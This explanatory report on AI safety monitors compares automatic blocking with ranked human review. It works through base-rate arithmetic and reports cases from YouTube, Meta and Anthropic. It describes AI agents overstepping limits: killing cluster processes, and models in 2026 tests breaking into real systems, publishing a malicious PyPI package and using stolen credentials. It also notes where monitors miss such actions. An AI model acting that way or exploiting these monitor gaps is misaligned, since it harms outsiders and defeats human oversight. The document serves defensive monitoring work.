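# Safety monitors that rank cases for human review instead of blocking automatically

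## What a monitor's score is and what it can trigger

A safety monitor is a program that reads what an AI system or its users do and scores how likely each case is to be misuse or misbehaviour. Misuse is when a person uses the system to cause harm, such as by writing malware. Misbehaviour is when the system itself acts against the wishes of the people it works for, such as by deleting records without permission. AI companies use monitors on their customers' conversations and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

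A monitor's score has no effect until software or a person acts on it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says detection leads to either automated safeguards or human review. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring works only if its signals reliably trigger a timely response, such as a review, a restriction of access or a rollback of the system. People can read only a tiny share of what a large service produces, so somebody has to decide which cases software handles alone, which cases a person sees, and in what order.

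### What a monitor reads and what it puts out

The case that a monitor scores may be one message, a whole conversation, the transcript of an agent's work or everything an account has done. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say it is now common to use a large language model as the monitor. This monitor reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts), or both. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* adds that a monitor can read neural activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. A small classifier trained on those numbers is called a probe, and probes form the first layer of the internal system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

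In *trusted monitoring*, a weaker model that its operators trust not to conspire scores a stronger one. Ordinary practice is broader than this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) treats a monitor's trustworthiness as a claim to test separately from its ability to detect anything.

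Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by what part of the record it sees, when it checks, and how it turns what it sees into a suspicion score. Their score runs from 1 to 10, and for most of their models it is the average of five runs. The score's accuracy depends heavily on what the monitor is asked to judge. They tested monitors on agents that had met a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks in it distinguished agents that obeyed the instruction from agents that refused about as well as chance. Its AUC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.52. When the monitor read the same text but judged the agent's current action, the AUC was 0.985.

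A long transcript yields many scores, which have to be reduced to one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) splits each transcript into chunks, measures each chunk against a reference level and keeps the highest result. One bad moment is then enough to flag a long session, as intended, but a long harmless session also has more chances to be flagged by mistake.

Monitors in use often produce more than a number. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic runs on its own model, Claude. After each reply, Claude fills in a short assessment: whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, a priority score for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

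### Three uses of a score

An *automatic block* is an action the software takes based on the score alone, without a human decision. When the score exceeds a cut-off, the software refuses the request, stops the tool call, switches the user to a weaker model or suspends the account. Two examples from *blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which detect and prevent jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code, which prevents destructive mistakes.

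With *review above a fixed cut-off*, a person reads and decides every case that scores high enough. Because the cut-off doesn't move, reviewers have more cases to read on busy days.

With *ranked review*, cases wait in a queue ordered by a priority score. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they run out of time. The review budget is the number of cases, or hours of reading, that they can manage in a given period.

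Real systems mix these. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an early public account of its enforcement, mentions automated actions, reviews triggered by rules and thresholds, and a prioritised queue of human reviews for edge cases and for auditing the automation. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) puts two cut-offs on a single payment-fraud score. The software approves transactions at or below the lower cut-off, blocks those at or above the upper one, and leaves the rest to people. The organisation sets one limit on fraud among the approved transactions and another on honest customers among the blocked ones. Reviewers mostly get the uncertain cases between the cut-offs. They see cases with the highest and lowest scores only when a random audit selects them.

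### A worked example

Take a service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The same monitor gives different results at three cut-offs, from strict to loose:

| Cut-off | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
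| A | 30 | 10 | 30% | 0.001% | 75% |
| B | 60 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| C | 80 | 10,000 | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (80 of 100 at C). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (10,000 of 999,900 at C, or about 1%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (80 of 10,080 at C).

At cut-off C, the monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, yet 125 of every 126 flags are false because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. One percent of nearly a million harmless conversations is about 10,000 false flags, and there are only 100 harmful conversations to find. These rates are still good for a monitor, and they are close to those Zhang and colleagues report for Anthropic's self-assessment, which flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1%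 false positive rate. The share of truly harmful conversations it flags could be higher or lower, since the 78% is measured against another program's verdicts.

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, gives the general formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

At cut-off C, precision is 0.00008 ÷ (0.00008 + 0.01), or 0.8%. Recall and the false positive rate depend on the monitor and its cut-off, so they stay the same when harm becomes rarer, but precision falls.

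The same arithmetic is easier to do in one's head with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by recall divided by the false positive rate. At C the multiplier is 80, so a flag raises the odds from about 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 125, and the flagged conversation is still almost certainly harmless. For most flags to be true at 80% recall, the monitor would have to wrongly flag fewer than 80 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, a false positive rate below 0.008%.

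Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in computer networks in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical deployment in which 1,000 of 100,000 interactions are attacks, and a defence stops 90% of the attacks while letting 99% of harmless interactions through. It stops 900 attacks and 990 harmless interactions, so its precision, the share of stopped interactions that are attacks, is 47.6%. If only 100 of the interactions are attacks, the false positive rate has to fall tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, to keep precision about the same (47.4%).

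Published test results mostly don't show this, because the people who build test sets include a large share of harmful cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, which is still two hundred times the base rate in the worked example, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of *difficult* harmless cases moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. The formula therefore needs a false positive rate measured on the service's own traffic, because a benchmark's rate may be well off.

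If half the conversations in a test set were harmful, cut-off C would score a precision of nearly 99%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on such balanced sets is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading. In the example, a monitor that never flags anything is right about 99.99% of the conversations, while the monitor at cut-off C is right about 99.0% of them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general, noting that a model can reach 99% accuracy without detecting any of them.

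The averages in the table also understate how many extra conversations a looser cut-off flags for each additional harmful one it catches. Going from A to B flags 1,020 more conversations, of which 30 are harmful, or one in 34. Going from B to C flags another 9,020, of which 20 are harmful, or one in 451. Whether catching those last 20 justifies the extra false flags depends on what a flag triggers, since a false flag may take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time or cause a customer to lose an account.

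Rarity also affects how to read a single score. The monitor's instructions in *Back to Basics* (2026) define 100 as certainty that the agent did something unacceptable and 50 as having no idea, and they suggest reading the score as a probability. These definitions conflict when harm is rare, because a monitor with no idea about a conversation in the example should give the base rate, 0.01%, rather than 50%. Scores are *calibrated* when they match frequencies, so that about 20% of cases scored 20% are harmful. Reviewers working down a ranked queue don't need calibrated scores, because they use only the order.

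### Ranked review is a cut-off that moves

Suppose the reviewers in the example can read 1,060 conversations a day. On an ordinary day, 1,060 conversations score above cut-off B, so the reviewers read the same conversations whether they use a fixed cut-off at B or a ranked queue.

If traffic doubles with the same mix of conversations, the fixed cut-off sends reviewers 2,120 cases. They can build up a backlog or leave half unread, in which case something other than the cut-off determines which half. The ranked queue still gives them 1,060 cases, as if the cut-off had been raised to a point between A and B. The share of harmful cases they reach drops below 60%, even though the monitor is unchanged. If traffic halves instead, the fixed cut-off produces 530 cases and leaves reviewers idle for half the day, while those using the ranked queue continue past B towards C. *Recall at budget*, the share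 of harmful cases that are among those reviewers have time to read, therefore depends on traffic and staffing as much as on the monitor.

Operators of fixed cut-offs end up doing something similar by hand. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran one detector of malicious software packages in two places. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, it worked at a false positive rate of 0.1% and raised about 2.2 false alarms a day next to 2.5 true ones. At a company that handled far fewer packages, the rate was 10%, and the false alarms came to 1.24 a day. The rates differ a hundredfold and the daily reading is about the same: a few minutes. (No attack reached the company during the 37 days, so the trial there measured only the workload.)

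Pramod and colleagues explain that a service sets its maximum false positive rate by how many cases its reviewers can handle, and accepts whatever precision results. They cap the rate at 10%, which is workable for a small deployment but in the example would send reviewers about 100,000 harmless conversations a day.

Either kind of review needs scores fine enough to separate cases. Whole-number scores produce ties, and a cut-off must include all of a tied group or none of it. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, this can leave part of the budget unused. Ties at the top are worse. Pramod and colleagues found that their intent-judging monitor could not get below a 63% false positive rate on planted instructions, because 63% of harmless transcripts had the maximum score. Such a monitor would still fill a ranked queue, but the order would be meaningless.

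### Who decides, when, and what happens below the line

Every one of these designs draws a line through the same list of scores. They differ in what happens on either side of it.

An automatic block stops every conversation that scores above the cut-off, and the block stands at least until someone appeals. At cut-off C, this interrupts 10,000 harmless conversations each day. Under either form of review, the same 10,000 false flags take up reviewers' reading time, and the users may never notice.

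A case that scores below the cut-off goes ahead without review. In a ranked queue, an unread case keeps its place, so a reviewer may reach it when there is time. Otherwise, the designs all leave the operator without information about unread cases. At cut-off B, the service confirms 60 harmful conversations a day and misses 40, but we know this only because the example stipulates a total of 100. A real operator does not know the total. Reviewers can measure precision by reading the flagged cases, but the base rate and recall depend on cases that no one has read.

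The timing of monitoring is partly a separate choice from whether to review or block. *Real-time monitoring* scores a case before the reply or action takes effect, and *offline monitoring* scores and reviews it afterwards. *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* distinguishes detection, which tolerates delay, from prevention, which does not. People need minutes or hours to review a case, so human review is mostly offline and blocking is mostly real-time. However, an operator can hold an action until a person approves it, or let software suspend accounts overnight based on the previous day's scores. Abbasi and colleagues study offline monitoring, in which an alert sends a finished session to an analyst. They specify that recall then counts hijacked sessions that someone identifies after the damage is done.

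In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email at a user's request at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An automatic block anywhere from message 25 up to that last email would have prevented at least part of the harm. A flag at message 71 is too late to prevent any of it, but can still lead a reviewer to the account.

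## Choosing between an automatic block and human review

Most flags are false, so automatic blocking also affects many people who did nothing wrong. If nearly every flag were true, operators would block on the score alone, because a block can prevent harm that a later review can only follow up. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### Arguments for each design

Speed matters most when an action is hard to undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session at the company in which Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier that checks commands before they run flagged these actions in time, faster than any human review queue could have.

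Software can also check every case, whereas people would need 50,000 hours a day to read all the conversations in the worked example at three minutes each. Software applies the same cut-off to every case, while people disagree with each other. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five professional penetration testers (people whom companies pay to attack their systems) judged whether AI agents had gone outside the limits their users set in 4,897 tool calls. The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of the calls, and on the rest the verdict would depend on who reviewed the call.

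An automatic block can also protect privacy, because no employee has to open a customer's conversation, which may contain medical details or trade secrets. This advantage shrinks when customers appeal or the operator audits its blocks, because someone then has to read the text.

The main argument for human review is that whether a use is harmful can depend on its context. Among the cybersecurity uses that Anthropic says it tries to block on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, are penetration testing and exploit development, which are everyday work for security professionals. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It says it expects to block both until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

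Software also has access to some context. Caldwell and colleagues tested eight language models as judges of those tool calls. When a judge saw only a fixed policy and the proposed call, recall was near zero for seven of the eight. When it also saw the user's request, recall rose to between 60% and 94%. A human reviewer's advantage is therefore access to information the monitor can't get, such as a signed contract or a customer's answer to a question. A reviewer who sees only the text the monitor saw and can't find out more adds much less.

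Review also prevents wrongful blocks. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers clear millions of automatically flagged videos each quarter. Reviewers can also discover harms that nobody has listed yet, whereas developers train a classifier on harms they already know. Even blocking systems depend on people to find harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, to test the classifier in Claude Code, the company collected 52 real examples of an agent overstepping its instructions. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

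### A rule for a single case

Suppose a case has probability *p* of being harmful, and does harm *H* if it is harmful and nobody intervenes. Blocking a harmless case costs *F*: the user's lost work and annoyance, and perhaps a lost customer. A review costs *R*. Reviewers recognise a share *s* of the harmful cases they read, and by the time they act, a share *d* of the harm has already happened. The expected costs are:

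| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the case alone | *pH* |
| Block it | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Review it | *R* + *pH*[1 − *s*(1 − *d*)] |

The expression in square brackets is the share of the harm that review fails to prevent. With *s* = 0.8 and no delay, this share is 20%, which comes from the cases that reviewers misjudge. As the delay grows, it approaches 100%.

Suppose a case has a 5% chance of being harmful, and *H* is 1,000, *F* is 20, *R* is 5 and *s* is 0.8. The expected loss is 50 if the case is left alone, 19 if it is blocked and 15 + 40*d* if it is reviewed, where *d* is the share of the harm that comes before the review. An instant review therefore has the lowest expected loss. Review and blocking tie when *d* is 10%, and blocking is better after any longer delay. When *d* reaches 87.5%, review is no better than leaving the case alone.

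Setting the costs equal in pairs gives the probabilities at which the best action changes. Blocking beats leaving alone when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *H*). Review beats leaving alone when *p* is above *R*/[*Hs*(1 − *d*)]. Blocking beats review when *p* is above (*F* − *R*)/(*F* + *H*[1 − *s*(1 − *d*)]). With the same costs as before:

| Share of harm done before review | Leave alone if *p* is | Review if *p* is | Block if *p* is |
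|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.6% | 0.6% to 6.8% | above 6.8% |
| 10% | below 0.7% | 0.7% to 5.0% | above 5.0% |
| 50% | below 1.3% | 1.3% to 2.4% | above 2.4% |
| 70% | below 2.0% | never | above 2.0% |

Review is best for cases in the middle. Delay narrows that range from both ends until it disappears at about 68%. A backlog therefore slows review and also leaves fewer cases worth reviewing.

Unlike a ranked queue, the rule needs calibrated scores. It also assumes that a block prevents all of the harm and that reviewers never punish a harmless user. When the queue is full, reading one case means not reading another, so *R* includes the value of reviewing the displaced case as well as the reviewer's wage. The rule also leaves out what reviewers learn from the cases they read, which is a reason to review some cases that it would block or ignore.

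Designers have the most control over *F*, the loss from a wrongful block. Suspending a harmless user's account causes a large loss, answering with a weaker model causes a smaller one, and asking an agent to try another way may cause almost none. If wrongly blocking a case is a smaller loss than reviewing it, review can't be better than blocking, however likely the case is to be harmful.

### Three designs on the worked example

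In the worked example, cut-off A flags 30 harmful and 10 harmless conversations a day, and cut-off B flags 60 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose again that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they read. The cost column uses the same values of *H*, *F* and *R* as before, and leaves out the 40 harmful conversations below B, which all three designs miss.

| Design | Harmful conversations dealt with | Harmless ones blocked | Reviews | Daily cost |
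|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block at B | 60, at once | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Review down to B | 48, after a delay | 0 | 1,060 | 17,300 + 48,000*d* |
| Block at A, review from A to B | 54: 30 at once, 24 after a delay | 10 | 1,020 | 11,300 + 24,000*d* |

Blocking conversations above A and reviewing the rest is better than reviewing everything, regardless of the review delay. Sending the 40 conversations above A to reviewers would spare ten harmless users from being blocked, but it would delay action on the 30 harmful conversations and let six of them through. Blocking conversations between A and B would interrupt 990 harmless users to stop 30 harmful conversations.

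The combined design also costs less than blocking everything above B if less than about 36% of the harm happens before review. If reviewers are so slow that half the harm happens before review, the combined design costs 23,300 a day, which is more than blocking at B.

These results depend heavily on *F*. Suppose the block is an account suspension that does 200 units of harm to a harmless user instead of 20. Blocking at B then does 200,000 units of harm a day, while the combined design stays below 40,000 however slow the reviewers are. If a wrongful block does only 1 unit of harm, blocking at B does 1,000 a day and human review adds no benefit. Blocking all the way down to C is then better still, because the extra 9,000 wrongful blocks do 9,000 units of harm and the extra 20 harmful conversations it stops would have done 20,000.

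### Accurate alarms that aren't worth acting on

At the original costs, automatically blocking every case flagged at cut-off C would prevent 80,000 of harm a day but cost harmless users 200,000. The service would be better off with no monitor, even though the monitor's error rates at C would look good in most published tests.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that raised an alarm when a simulated robot arm controlled by an AI model seemed to be failing at its task. They restored the simulation to saved moments and ran it forward again 128,340 times, to compare what happened when the robot carried on with what happened when something intervened. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests across five measures of detection and timing. But when the researchers also counted what was lost by stopping the robot and restarting the task at each alarm, using the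 monitors was no better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

Their explanation is a break-even false alarm rate. Adapted to blocking, it is:

highest affordable false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × recall × (*H* ÷ *F*)

Here *p* is the base rate. In the worked example, the highest acceptable rate is 0.3% at cut-off B, where the actual rate is 0.1%, and 0.4% at cut-off C, where the actual rate is 1%. For the robots, even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately should interrupt no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The limit was 1.01% for one real monitor, which counted the steps since the arm last made progress. The researchers had tuned it to interrupt 5% of successful runs, and on new runs it interrupted 7.25%.

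Intervention was hard to justify for the robots in the study because every failure was a timeout. Stopping a failing robot early saved some time but prevented no damage, while a false alarm threw away a run that would have succeeded. Misuse of an AI system can do far more harm than a wrongful block, which raises the tolerable rate of false alarms. But misuse is also much rarer, which lowers that rate. It occurs in 0.01% of conversations in the example, while 11% to 14% of robot runs failed in the main experiments. Intervening sometimes helped when failures were more common. One monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests on deliberately weakened robots, with the largest gain where 34% of runs failed. Responding to an alarm with a short recovery movement instead of a restart also reduced the net loss from intervening by a factor of 3 to 13, though not reliably to zero.

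### What blocking classifiers cost in use

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the early version of its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the added refusals as refusals of harmless queries. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. The early version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

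*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that reduced both compute use and refusals. A probe checks all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. The probe never refuses a query itself, so it can have many false alarms. In a month of scoring live traffic without acting on the scores, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

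The new design reduced refusals by less than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the earlier design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and against that baseline refusals fell by about a third. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the earlier one did. For a well-defined category of harm, operators can now practically screen everything in real time, and wrongful blocks are a bigger drawback than the extra computation.

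These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where few ordinary users make requests near the boundary, whereas much ordinary cybersecurity work resembles an attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic tuned the classifiers this conservatively to release the model sooner. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, but the burden on users is clearly far greater. It grew further when Anthropic fixed a gap that Amazon researchers had reported, because the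 improved classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

In biology, the potential harm can be large enough to justify blocking even when misuse is very unlikely. If *H* is 1,000,000 and *F* stays at 20, blocking is worthwhile at any probability above 0.002%. The base rate in the worked example is five times that, so an operator with no monitor would do best to block everything. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Users whose queries set off the classifier got an answer from a less capable model, which kept *F* down. In August 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it,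 biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

### YouTube and Meta moved the line in opposite directions

In spring 2020, YouTube had fewer reviewers at work because of the pandemic. It could remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, or let software remove videos that no person had seen. It chose software, and in the second quarter it removed about 11 million videos, more than twice as many as in the first. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

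TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

When reviewers stopped checking, appeals doubled and a larger share of them succeeded, so wrongful removals almost certainly rose. The actual error rate is unknown. Reinstated videos were about 1.5% of all removals, but fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, and nobody knows how many of the other owners had a good case but didn't appeal. The 50% success rate covers only people who thought an appeal was worth making.

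The benefit of automatic removal was speed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. Some of those would have found few viewers anyway, so the figure overstates the harm prevented. YouTube also made mistaken removals less harmful to uploaders by not issuing its usual account strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless its systems were very confident. It later brought human moderators back. YouGov, citing the Financial Times, reported that YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, believed computers lack people's grasp of cultural context and nuance.

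In January 2025, by contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that filters that had looked for any violation would focus on illegal and severe ones. The company would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. The filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" as a result. Meta also planned to require agreement between several reviewers more often before a removal, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). These changes fit the rule that the probability needed for a block rises as the harm gets smaller.

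Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows increases in prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which the report attributes partly to the work on reducing mistakes and partly to more sharing of such content. The prevalence of bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

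On these figures, Meta made a good trade, cutting mistakes sharply while views of violent content rose by two or three in every 10,000. But Meta supplied both sets of figures, and the measurements are shaky. Social Media Today questioned how Meta calculated a later figure of about 90% precision, since it seemed to depend on whether users complained. Averages can also hide harm that falls on a few people. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of comments aimed at lawmakers. After the change, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. A before-and-after count can't separate the effect of Meta's policy from that of a more heated political year, but increases of that size could easily go unnoticed in an average over everything people see on Facebook.

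More recent figures are even harder to interpret. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of violent content on Facebook was 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. Over the same period, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement. A better monitor can reduce harm without a lower cut-off, and improving the monitor may matter more than where the company sets the cut-off.

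### Asking the user to approve every action

A coding agent can wait while its user approves or refuses the next command, so review involves no delay and *d* in the rule is zero. The weak point is *s*, the chance that the user notices a problem. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates alone are little evidence that users miss problems, since most commands are harmless and should be approved.

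In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate didn't change.

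With *s* at 0.136, the review in the earlier calculation would carry a loss of 43 even if the reader's time counted for nothing and the harm hadn't started, against 19 for blocking. The testers weren't working on their own code, though, and had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Real use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

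Permission prompts are about the worst way to use human attention, because they show a busy person every action, unranked by risk, and nearly all of those actions are fine. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is rarer and worth thinking about. The experiment is evidence against unfiltered review, but it is weak evidence about how trained reviewers would perform with a ranked queue.

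The classifier also misses some risky actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of the 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a tougher test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, who wrote deliberately ambiguous requests, such as instructions to clean up old branches. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in that test. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

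Caldwell and colleagues tested a similar check on 4,897 tool calls, 7.7% of which broke the user's limits. Their recommended low-cost judge caught 87% of those violations, and half of its flags were correct. The setting they recommend for high stakes caught 94%, but it flagged 19% of all calls, and only 39% of those flags were correct. An average run had 49 calls, so at that setting the check would interrupt a user about nine times per run. Most of those interruptions would be unnecessary, and people learn to click "approve" without checking when that happens.

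Claude Code avoids most of this by making a wrongful block easy to recover from. It blocks single actions on weak evidence, but the agent gets the reason for each denial and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a wrongful denial usually leads to just one retry. The user reviews the session only after three denials in a row or twenty in total, when more evidence has accumulated.

### Which monitors would have caught Anthropic's 2026 incidents

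In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

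The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a quick review to interrupt them. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored only some high-risk tests in real time and had generally run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic didn't find the earliest incident, from January, until August, when even a good reviewer could no longer prevent the harm. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

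Anthropic then ran its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for escapes from the test environment | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Live cybersecurity classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Flagged, once the model had noted the harm itself |

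The live monitors did better, but the reasons limit what we can conclude from that. The cybersecurity classifiers fired within the first 7,000 tokens, while reading the instructions and before the models had done anything. They would have stopped a harmless exercise just as fast, and Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much. Auto mode's instructions, by contrast, allowed the hacking that such exercises call for, and the research model's attack looked like a normal exercise, which explains auto mode's 7%. Anthropic built the new escape monitor after the incidents and for this kind of failure, so catching them was the minimum to expect of it.

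The offline monitor's miss is more surprising. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had argued that offline classifiers can outperform live ones because they don't have to answer instantly and can use more computing power. Extra time didn't help with the Mythos 5 transcript, but when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

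Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This fits the rule for an internal test, since a wrongful stop wastes one test run and a missed attack can hurt outsiders. The person alerted can then find out whether the environment was misconfigured, which they couldn't learn from a score. That still depends on the person taking the alert seriously. In a separate check of its training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms.

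## Scoring cases and putting them in order

Reviewers who can't read every case need to start where their time does the most good. One approach is to rank cases by how likely they are to be harmful. Google's Content Safety API, which screens images and videos for child sexual abuse, gives higher review priority to content that is more likely to be abusive, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. This suits a queue in which every case concerns the same harm. It works less well for a general misuse queue that mixes spam, fraud and attempts to build weapons, because the most likely violations are often the least serious.

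### Probability or harm per minute

Suppose three cases are waiting:

| Case | Probability of harm | Size of the harm | Minutes to review | Expected harm | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Y | 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Z | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |

Ranking by probability gives the order X, Z, Y. Ranking by expected harm per minute gives Y, X, Z. A reviewer with 35 minutes who goes by probability reads X and Z, and can expect to find 0.9 violations and 36 units of harm. Going by harm per minute, the same reviewer reads Y and X in 15 minutes and can expect to find 0.65 violations and 56 units of harm. Probability finds more violations, and harm per minute prevents more harm. (When reading times differ, the order that finds the most violations is strictly probability divided by minutes, which here is also X, Z, Y.)

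A case's priority should count only the harm that a review can still prevent. In the notation of the single-case rule, the priority is *pHs*(1 − *d*) divided by the minutes of review. The table assumes that no harm has happened yet and that reviewers are equally good at recognising all three cases. If 90% of Y's harm has already happened, Y's priority falls from 5 to 0.5 and Y goes last, so software has to recalculate the order while cases wait.

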